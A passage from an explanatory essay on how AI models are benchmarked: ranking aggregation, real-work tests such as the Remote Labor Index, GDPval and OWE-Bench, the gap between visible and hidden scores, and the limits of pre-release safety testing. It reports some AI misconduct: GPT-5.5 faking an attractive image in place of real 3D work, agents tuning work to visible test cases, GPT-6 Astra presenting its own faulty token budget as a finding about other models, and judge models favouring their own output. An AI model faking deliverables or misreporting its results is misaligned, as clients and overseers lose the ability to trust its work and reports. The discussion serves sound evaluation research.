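A cleverer formula can't remove the problem entirely. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of these conditions:

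- it works for every possible set of rankings
- if every voter prefers A to B, so does the result
- no single voter always decides the result
- the order of A and B depends only on how voters rank A against B

Win rates violate the last condition. The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use more than rankings, but they have a related weakness. Replacing half the labels of one test with random ones halves the gap between any two models on that test without changing their order. The test then counts for half as much in the average, which can change the winner, as with the two systems for answering customers.

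Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes of this kind that would disturb existing rankings most, so the shifts they found are worst cases. In more than half of eleven win-rate rankings, adding weaker models could move a model in the top fifth by at least half the length of that group. Seven of the eleven covered only 26 image generators, so the top fifth was about five models and the shift could be as small as two places. More generally, they found that the more the individual tests disagree, the easier it is to change the combined ranking. The ranking from ImageNet, split into 20 separate tests, was almost impossible to change because all 20 ranked the models alike.

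An average therefore works best when the tests agree, which is also when it is least needed. When they disagree, a user may do better to look at the few that resemble their own task. Even a single benchmark can hide such disagreement. Neuhof and Benjamini's *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* finds that model rankings vary substantially between the subjects within MMLU. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) finds much more decisive preferences between models when it groups comparisons by language and kind of task than when it groups them at random.

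### Which ability does a test measure?

Users could pick relevant tests more easily if each test's name reliably described what it measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for evidence of content validity, meaning that a test's items adequately cover the ability it is named after. They cite Raji and colleagues (2021), who argue that only tests of well-specified tasks can have content validity, which rules out many tests of "general" language understanding. For language models, Freiesleben and Zezulka also stress convergent and divergent validity, two standard checks in psychology. Tests of the same ability should agree, and more closely than tests of different abilities do.

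Zhang and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of both checks. Before equal training, the two mathematics tests agreed with each other less (τ = 0.55) than mathematics tests agreed with tests of common sense (0.64), so a model's rank on one mathematics test was a poor guide to its rank on the other. After equal training, the two mathematics tests agreed more with each other (0.84) than mathematics tests did with tests of common sense (0.72), as expected. But a single factor then accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores, so tests named after several abilities were mostly measuring one. This may be specific to small language models, or it may reflect how similar the tests are, since nearly all are multiple-choice.

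*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review by Bean and colleagues, suggests that few test-makers collect such evidence. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks define an ability, choose tasks to represent it and score the answers. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. When a model does well on a reasoning test, the conclusion that it can reason is therefore usually based on the test's name. Nickel's theorem gives a separate reason to doubt claims about a whole domain, namely the gaps in what people have recorded.

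Free-form answers are also hard to score because they seldom have one correct wording. Many evaluators use another language model as the judge. According to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, such judges favour their own output. Statisticians can correct for this with a few human labels, but when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

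### Competitions with fresh, hidden data

Sculley and colleagues, who work or worked at Kaggle, think that splitting data into training and test sets can still work if the test cases are new. They propose treating a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. Under that rule, no published benchmark remains trustworthy, and other researchers can't exactly reproduce a trustworthy result. Sculley and colleagues accept this loss and want to replace fixed tests with a steady supply of competitions in which many teams work on the same new problems at the same time.

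Such a competition can keep its answers from leaking into training data in several ways. In one on protein function, 1,625 teams submitted predictions before laboratories had determined the answers. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international group of mathematicians wrote new problems. The Konwinski Prize, a version of SWE-bench, froze the submitted models for three months, then tested them on bugs that users had reported during that time.

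Kaggle's history shows how hard this is even with hidden data. In a contest to find artificial "alien" signals in radio telescope recordings, the organisers matched the average and spread of the fake signals to the background. But they computed the fakes with less numerical precision, and the tiny difference that remained was enough to identify them. The file timestamps also revealed the answers. Competitors found these faults because they had a reason to look, which is an argument for competitions, since nobody may be looking for leaks in an ordinary benchmark.

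The people behind the proposal have a stake in it, since Kaggle hosts such contests and belongs to Google, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that. A frozen model can't have trained on events after the freeze. However, fresh data can't make the problems representative of anyone's work, or provide a score for tasks that have none. Sculley and colleagues define a competition as having an objective scoring function, which excludes much of what people ask of language models. The safest form also excludes some companies, because teams must hand over their models to run on an isolated computer and some companies won't.

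### Questions about the future

Forecasting takes this idea furthest, because the answers don't exist yet when the training text is written. Text from March, for example, can't contain the answer to whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. Splitting recorded ratings by date similarly keeps later ratings out of training.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare AI systems, or bots, with people who have strong forecasting records. The spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, all of which would be settled between January and May. To compare the two sides, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals and those of the ten best bots. The score is logarithmic. If p is the probability that the bots gave to what then happened, and q the probability that the professionals gave it, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is essentially

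100 × ln(p/q).

If the professionals gave 80 percent to an event that occurred and the bots gave 65 percent, the bots score about −21. Zero means equal accuracy. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for all six rounds:

| Round | Bots' average score | Professionals significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
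| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals were clearly better, with a 95 percent interval from −28.63 to −11.41. In summer 2026 the data showed no clear difference between the two sides (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of roughly 6 points either way, so either side could be a few points ahead, but a gap of 20 points is no longer plausible. Contamination can't explain the change, and an easier set of questions can't readily explain it either, since both sides answer the same ones.

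The tie is between teams of the best forecasters on each side. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking. A second test, ForecastBench, also suggests parity, but its evidence on human performance is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected forecasts from its human experts in 2024 and has extrapolated since, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

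Forecasting questions meet exact scoring best of the five conditions for a useful test, because people write them so that events will settle the answers. But a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. An event with a 70 percent chance fails to happen three times in ten, so only an average over many questions is informative.

New forecasting questions are easy to write and need no labelling, but their answers take weeks or months to arrive, and the answer to a question about 2040 would come too late to be useful for testing. Many questions may also depend on the same election or war, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of questions. Good human forecasts for comparison are expensive to collect, as ForecastBench's use of old ones shows.

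Whether the test cases come from the same source as the cases in use depends on the user. An analyst who wants probabilities for well-defined events in the next few months is asking questions similar to the tournament's. A minister who asks what might go wrong with a new policy is not, since someone first has to turn the worry into questions with checkable answers. The tournaments also don't require bots to update their forecasts, while an analyst would want a new forecast whenever the news changed.

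The remaining two conditions hold in the tournament but can fail outside it. A bot's forecast on Metaculus hardly affects the event, and the bot loses some points if the forecast is bad. If a health ministry acts on a forecast of an epidemic, its response may prevent the outbreak and make the forecast look wrong, as can happen with a useful sepsis alert. If the ministry relies on a forecast that no epidemic is coming and the forecast is wrong, people may die.

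## Tests built from real work

A forecast can be checked once the outcome is known, but someone who knows the trade has to judge whether a floor plan, a legal memo or the design of an experiment is any good. Since 2025, several groups have built tests from such work, using jobs that people do or have been paid to do. They compare what an AI agent delivers with what a professional would. An agent here is a language model that can run software, edit files and often browse the web, and that works through a job in many steps without a person directing each one.

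### Where the tasks come from and who judges them

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on the online freelance marketplace Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. A tree-care company needed a one-minute animated advertisement to fit a recorded voiceover. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's as a reasonable client would. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the agent's work at least as good. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the average project took 29 hours by the freelancers' own accounts and cost the client about $600.

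OpenAI commissioned new tasks for its own test, *GDPval* (2025). It picked 44 occupations in which people work largely on computers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. One task is to write a price quotation for a customer of a medical equipment maker, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. A task takes a professional about seven hours. Other professionals compare the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

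Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built tests from its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a small first attempt, in which one researcher gave AI agents three tasks that people there had done. The agents failed all three. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger test from October 2026. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had roughly the context a new employee would get, including its own workspace and Google account, and made one attempt per task without human help. Epoch graded the results against a rubric, a list of what it would expect from an employee's work.

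| Test | Source of the tasks | What the agent receives | Who judges, and by what standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 finished freelance projects | the client's brief and files | people: at least as good as the freelancer's delivery |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks written by professionals | full instructions, sometimes with files | professionals: better than or equal to an expert's version |
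| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | instructions and a folder of mostly irrelevant files | a language model: facts on a rubric |
| Epoch's staff tasks | 11 tasks from one organisation | a new employee's context and accounts | Epoch: every point expected of an employee |

These percentages can't be compared directly. A Remote Labor Index score of 50 percent would mean that half the projects were fit to hand over. An average of 50 percent on Epoch's rubric could mean that every task was half right and none was usable. The comparison with a human version also depends on how carefully that person worked, since hurried work is easier to match.

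### Two years of scores

The best agent on the Remote Labor Index has improved very quickly:

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best agent at release | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Anthropic published the November figure in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* when it released the model. With 240 projects, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the rise is too large to be due to chance.

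Better test conditions explain some of the gain. Brand and Burnham point out that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026, each agent had up to 24 hours and a desktop with over 30 professional applications, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second agent also criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. But Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4 percent after the organisers had extended the time limit and installed more software, so most of the later gain probably came from better models and the added critic.

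GDPval scores started far higher, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 47.6 percent wins and ties against human experts and GPT-5 at 38.8 percent in the first results. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, including 14 points of ties, while the best Remote Labor Index score that month was about 4 percent. Both tests consist of realistic paid work, but their results suggest very different levels of AI ability. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, which language models do well, whereas many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index need video, music or 3D models. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article about that model's ARC-AGI-3 results.

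On Epoch's tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the rubric in October. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models still failed the tasks, because Epoch would have rejected or returned all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The points the models earned may also have been the easier ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

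*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported a new round of tests with six recent models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use models as graders.

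### When no program can check the answer

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Remote Labor Index tried to automate it with an agent that opened both deliveries in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The paper adjusted the agent's threshold until it gave four earlier models about the same combined score as people had, 3.3 percent, and then tried the agent on two new models.

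| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge put the models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90), but it gave the newer ones two to three times the credit they deserved. One project called for photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, but operating 3D software is one of the things agents do worst. The Center for AI Safety concludes that an automated judge can track relative progress but can't measure how much work an agent can do. The judge's makers had also calibrated it on the output of older models and then applied it to the newer ones, whose output had a different distribution.

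Human judges aren't exact scorers either. On GDPval, the automated grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. Adding judges helps if their disagreements are mistakes. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and experts err independently, each being right with probability p. Two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.71 when p is about 0.82. A majority of three would then be right about 92 percent of the time, which would be good enough for most purposes. But if two managers disagree because one wants a short report and the other a thorough one, adding more managers only shows which preference is more common.

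Automatic tests can miss faults even in software, where a program can run the code and check the result. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written repairs to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed the original human repairs, without being told which were which, and accepted 68 percent of them, although the projects had adopted them all. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that had passed the automatic tests. Some broke other parts of the program, and others were poorly written or didn't follow the project's conventions.

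METR's study shows that passing the hidden tests measured something narrower than most readers of SWE-bench scores supposed. It doesn't show that half of these repairs were useless, because the agents had no chance to fix them in response to reviewers' comments, which human contributors can usually do. The models in the study also dated from 2025 or earlier.

### Measuring the worker instead of the work

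People buy AI tools to get more done, but judging a finished file doesn't show whether they will. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that evaluators should measure utility, which they define as the change in what a person can achieve by using the system. They list 28 cases from education, medicine, law and software in which systems scored well but weren't useful, including the Epic sepsis model. These cases don't show how common such failures are, but the definition is sensible, and METR has tried to measure something close to it.

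*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 developers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

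No benchmark of the time would have led anyone to expect this, and the developers didn't expect it either. But the trial covered an unusual group. They knew their code so well that an assistant could add little, and their projects had high standards that the AI's suggestions often failed to meet. A newcomer to the same code might have benefited a good deal.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR explains in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that it doesn't trust these figures because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and many who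 did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, much as ratings are missing from a recommender's records, and the true time saving was probably larger.

### Cases the agent can see and cases it can't

An agent that works alone has to decide when a job is finished. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can do this. Experts in each field wrote its 26 engineering tasks, which include designing an electric aircraft, sizing the concrete structure of tall buildings, speeding up a database and rebuilding machine parts from drawings. Agents get between 4 and 18 hours. They can test their work on the cases provided, but their score comes from hidden cases of the kind an engineer would expect from the description. For the aircraft, the hidden cases are 34 simulated flights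 with varied wind and construction faults.

No task has a pass mark. If r is the result, b the result of the starting solution and c an estimate of the best attainable result, the score is

(r − b) / (c − b),

cut off at 0 and 1. Fourteen models each made eight attempts at every task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6 percent, GPT-6 Astra 44.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 41.6.

Cole and colleagues could score the provided and hidden cases in the same way on 21 tasks. On those tasks, the finished work scored about 18 points higher on the provided cases, a difference they call the deployment gap. They also gave each model the log of its own run and asked it to forecast both scores. The models expected a gap of only 5.5 points and overestimated their scores on the hidden cases by 21 points on average. They were also asked for ranges that would contain the hidden-case score 80 percent of the time, but their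 ranges contained it 55 percent of the time.

The size of the gap depended on how the provided cases related to the hidden ones.

| Provided cases | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|
| drawn in the same way as the hidden ones | 10.6 |
| supplied together with their answers | 20.9 |
| different from the hidden ones by design | 23.8 |

On five of the nine tasks in the first group, the gap was at most 3.1 points, similar to the difference between public and private scores in Kaggle contests. The largest gaps were on two tasks that deliberately required transfer, one to unfamiliar machines and one to satellite pictures of new regions. On these two, the visible scores were 67 to 70 points higher than the hidden scores. The models predicted some loss, but their predicted hidden scores were 75 to 82, while the actual scores were 24 to 33.

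The visible scores still ranked the work mostly correctly. Across the fourteen models, the visible and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.96. Choosing the attempt with the highest visible score from a model's eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random choice, about half the gain from choosing by the hidden score itself. This agrees with Hardt's view that rankings carry over even when accuracy figures do not.

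Rankings based on visible scores were unreliable where agents had fitted their work to the visible cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35 points between its visible and hidden scores, about twice the typical gap, and ranking by visible scores would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. On two tasks that involved rebuilding machine parts, it came first on the visible cases but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. On the task with unfamiliar machines, every attempt by every model scored perfectly on the visible cases, so those scores couldn't separate the attempts. In software, one attempt in seven passed every visible check and then scored zero on the hidden workloads. Across the 21 tasks, the larger the gap, the less useful the visible scores were for choosing between attempts (a rank correlation of −0.81).

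Cole and colleagues gave some finished runs another hour and told the agents to keep a change only if it did better on the provided cases. The agents became more cautious, resubmitting their old work unchanged 18 percent of the time instead of 3 percent, but their scores on the hidden cases stayed the same. Their checks resembled the provided cases. For instance, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up a version of Python for small devices, but tuned it to the practice programs.

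The ranking also changed with the deadline. When agents had an eighth of the full time or less, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points, but with the full time, Fable 5.2 led by 10 points. A deadline could affect the score even if the agent never reached it. Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft with an eight-hour deadline than with a four-hour one, although most of its eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The models may therefore rank differently for an employer whose deadlines differ from the benchmark's.

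These figures come from tasks chosen to be hard. The organisers kept 26 of the about 400 proposed tasks that passed the automatic checks, and rejected any on which a leading agent got two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. The hidden cases are also simulations or recorded data, so the deployment gap measures the difference between two tests. The difference between a simulated flight and a real one could be larger.

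*LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how testing a part alone can mislead about the whole. A kernel is a short program that performs one operation on a graphics processor, and AI agents have become good at writing faster ones. An agent rewrote the kernel for one layer of an image-recognition network. The new version was substantially faster when tested alone, but it made the whole network slower. The separate test used fresh data that the processor had to fetch from its main memory, and the agent had found a better way to fetch it. In the complete network, the previous layer had just produced the data, which was still in fast memory, so better fetching could gain little and the new access pattern slowed the network down.

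A kernel that reads past the end of its data can also pass a separate test, because the neighbouring memory happens to be available, and then crash the full model. Zeng and colleagues therefore accept a new kernel only after it has improved the complete model. With that rule, their agents sped up all ten language models they tried, by a factor of about 4 on one type of processor and 7 on another. They could test this way easily because they had the complete model and could time it exactly, whereas an architect's client can't build the house to check each drawing.

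### Twenty steps at 97 percent

A long job can fail even if the agent is good at every part of it. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 97 percent of the time, errors are independent and nobody repairs them. The chance that the whole job is right is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

If a job takes 20 independent steps and an agent must get every one right, a 97 percent success rate per step gives it a 54 percent chance of finishing the job, and 99 percent gives it an 82 percent chance. For a 90 percent chance, it needs about 99.5 percent per step. A test of single steps would make the 97 and 99 percent agents look almost equal. Even with 1,000 single-step test cases, a measured 97 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1 point, so the chance of finishing the job could be anywhere from 44 to 68 percent.

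The assumptions matter a great deal. If the agent notices and repairs half its errors, its effective success rate rises to 98.5 percent per step and it finishes 74 percent of jobs. If it instead gets every step wrong in 3 percent of jobs and none wrong in the rest, it finishes 97 percent. Real agents do revise their work, and every model in OWE-Bench scored higher with more time. But an early mistake can mislead the agent at every later step, as when GPT-6 Astra based its findings on a faulty token budget.

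Results on long jobs are mixed. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports on Agents' Last Exam, a set of 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals. Partly correct work gets no credit. In July 2026 the best system completed 26.2 percent of the assignments. The systems averaged 2.6 percent on the hardest group, which requires keeping track of many steps over a long stretch of work. These assignments were probably harder in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole drop.

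On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less successful on jobs that had taken people longer. They wrote programs in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a musician can do quickly. This is consistent with the calculation, which depends on the number of steps and the reliability of each, but it means that human hours are a poor measure of either, at least across such varied work. The same calculation also explains how scores on whole jobs can rise sharply while scores on single steps barely change. Going from 97 to 99 percent per step raises the success rate on a 20-step job from about 54 to 82 percent.

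### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests give the agent a single, complete set of instructions. OpenAI found that models did better on GDPval with more context and considerably worse when the instructions left things out. In office work, finding out what the boss wants is often a large part of the job. Brand and Burnham note that in all three sets they reviewed, the agent works from one fixed prompt and can't ask a question or show a draft. The tasks also leave out the policies, strategy and partly remembered history that a worker has to take into account. This simplification is more realistic for the Remote Labor Index, since freelancers do work from a brief. APEX-Agents adds duplicate files and unfinished projects to its folders to imitate the disorder of a real workplace, though nobody has established how realistic the result is.

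Missing context can make a score too high or too low. Tidy instructions make the job easier than it would be in an office, and a ban on asking questions makes it harder. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, so testing an agent entirely alone also doesn't match the most common use.

Conditions also change after a test is written. Over half of GDPval's tasks involve web research, and Brand and Burnham found that two of the 220 public tasks had sources that no longer worked properly. About 5 percent of the tasks are written as if from a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future. A model that can look up what happened has an easier job than the professional who wrote the comparison version. The same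 leak of future information affects recommenders. Replacing the outdated tasks would fix this, but scores from before and after the change would not be comparable.

The most serious omission is probably work that was never turned into a task. Projects in the Remote Labor Index had to produce something that judges could assess by looking or listening, which is why so many involve design, video and music. GDPval excludes physical work, work that depends on unwritten knowledge and anything involving personal data. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* compared existing benchmarks with a list of the activities that make up people's jobs. GDPval covered 47.8 percent of these activities, more than any other benchmark, and all the benchmarks together covered 56.5 percent.

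These exclusions matter because the excluded tasks differ from the included ones. Test-makers leave tasks out partly because they are hard to grade. Calming an angry customer or deciding which of two projects to cancel, for example, leaves no file that a stranger could mark. Tasks that are hard to grade are also hard to train for, since developers need some signal of success to train on. Test scores may therefore overstate how well models do the excluded tasks, and the tests can't measure by how much.

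### A tie on the index and a gap at work

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, a record at the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with it. The two are 17 points apart on Epoch's staff tasks. People who doubt that benchmarks predict usefulness can cite this pair, because an employer choosing between the two by the index would have had an even chance of picking the one that did much worse on those tasks.

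OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and met 65 percent of Epoch's rubric in October. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on the index but again met 65 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, the newer model's benchmark gains did not raise its score on these tasks.

But this is thin evidence, because the October set had 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. With so few tasks, an average difference of 17 points is statistically significant at the usual level only if the standard deviation of the differences across tasks is less than about 25 points. It could easily be larger on work as varied as graphic design and data-centre research. A gap between models that tie on the index shows that the index leaves out something that matters at Epoch, but it doesn't contradict the index, because a tie gives no basis for predicting which model will do better.

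Others are more impressed by how far both kinds of score have risen. According to Epoch AI, the best index score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months. When the first GDPval results came out, the newsletter Import AI called such tests "ecologically valid", meaning that they resemble real working conditions, and predicted that very strange things would happen to the economy. Brand and Burnham are more cautious, but they too expect progress on these test sets to be accompanied by greater usefulness in real work, more for isolated tasks than for whole jobs.

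The joint rise shows that benchmark progress has some connection to work. If developers had only been learning to pass tests, the judges of freelance projects would not have accepted sixteen times as many deliveries. However, any two quantities that rise over the same period will be correlated, so the joint rise is little evidence that one can predict the other for two models released in the same month. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied on the index at 169, and Anthropic's table gives both about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The index also correctly ranked Fable 5.2 above both, but its lead of only five points did not indicate that it would complete twice as many projects.

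Benchmarks reliably separate models of different generations, as ImageNet did with landmark designs, but they are much worse at separating close rivals. People can learn a lot about how fast AI is improving from the trend in scores, but a firm can't rely on it to choose between this month's two best models.

The firm can't look up the answer on a real-work set either, because those sets also disagree. The research company SemiAnalysis released a test called GDPx in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that sampling work by its share of GDP is a mistake, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the best models are worth their price. They cover eleven such fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately omit government, real estate and insurance. The best model at launch scored 12 percent. Later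 that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they found it poor at software engineering. It had finished well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks.

Real-work sets are therefore samples like any other, each with its own distribution Q. One population is Upwork projects that a judge can assess by eye, and another is expensive problems in chip design. These sets improve the standard of success, because a client's acceptance is closer to what people want from the work than a multiple-choice score is. But users still have to check whether the tasks resemble their own. Tasks from Epoch's own staff are about as close to Epoch's target distribution as a test can get, but there are very few of them, and they don't represent the work of a law firm or a hospital.

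Even for Epoch, the set of tasks changes as models improve. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. The published October average therefore covers the work that Epoch had not yet handed over to models. If tasks count equally, a perfect score on a twelfth task would have raised that average from 65 to about 68 percent.

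## Testing before release when errors in use are costly

An employer who gets an unreadable chart from a model can throw it away and ask again. The mistake wastes a few minutes and shows what the model does badly, much as a lost game or a poor film suggestion does. Other errors can't be undone, such as when an agent deletes the only copy of a company's records, publishes a patient's medical history or gives someone working instructions for a weapon. The developer can learn from these errors too, but only after the harm is done, so testing before release matters much more.

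Errors do more harm when more people use a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. A few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can appear in all three at once. A developer can't recall a model after publishing its parameters for anyone to download.

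### What 10,000 tests without a failure can rule out

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a run at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 10,000 tests, p is about 0.0003, or 0.03 percent. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate allows up to 30,000 failures a day.

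| Tests passed without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures per day in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

To be confident of no more than one failure a day, the developer would need to run 300 million tests without a failure. If a person took one minute to check each result, checking them all would take about 2,500 working years. A program could check them faster, but it would have to miss almost no failures.

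A model with a rare fault will usually pass a test of ordinary size. If it fails once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures, but at 100 million uses a day the model would fail about 1,000 times a day. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where products often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Computer scientists can't yet give such robust assurances about an AI system's harmful behaviour.

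Even the figure of 0.03 percent assumes that the tests are independent draws from the same distribution as the uses, that the model behaves the same way in both, and that somebody notices every failure. If the 10,000 tests are 100 situations with 100 variations each, they may be worth only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises to 3 percent. Failures in use may not be independent either. Every copy of a model has the same faults, so a change to one popular website could set off thousands of failures in an afternoon, after months with none.

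Testers can do much better than random sampling when they know what to look for. Suppose an agent fails only when someone asks it to tidy a shared folder that has no backup. One use in 10,000 involves such a request, and the agent deletes something important in a tenth of these cases. Its overall failure rate is therefore one in 100,000, so random tests would probably miss the fault. If testers wrote 100 such cases, their probability of missing it would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. But testers have to think of this kind of request first, and the developer can't calculate the overall failure rate from the result without knowing how often people make such requests.

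### Claims about training and claims about use

No sample size can establish that a model will behave the same way in use as in tests, because that depends on what the model has learned. In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, Richard Ngo argues that people who debate the dangers of AI should say whether each claim is about the training process or the resulting system.

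He expects developers to train advanced systems with a mixture of human and automatic judgements, which score the system's behaviour and so shape it. After release, people give the system instructions in ordinary language, and the scoring no longer plays any part. They then have to hope that the system has acquired the aim of acting as people would approve. Knowing that training rewarded honesty is therefore not enough to show that the system will be honest with its users, because that depends on the aim it acquired. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin is a harmless example of an acquired aim that differed from what the scoring rewarded.

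Ngo doesn't conclude that such a mismatch will be disastrous. In the comments on his post, he criticises arguments that infer danger from the vast range of goals a machine could have. He argues that people build only a small part of what is possible, and that experience with earlier technology suggests they mostly build things that do what they want. A reader answered that most new technologies have also had unintended side effects. Both precedents are weak evidence about neural networks, because they come from machines whose designers chose how they would work, whereas a neural network's developers choose only how to train it.

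### Why a passed safety test can mislead

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, begins his essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes, 2022) with car safety, where testing works well. Manufacturers crash some cars on purpose and drive others on quiet roads. If they miss a fault, it usually causes a handful of accidents and a recall at worst. Drug developers also test in stages, from test tubes to animals to people. Karnofsky thinks most AI research is similar, since a company can find out how well a program transcribes speech before building a product on it. But he gives four reasons why testing whether a very capable system is safe may be different.

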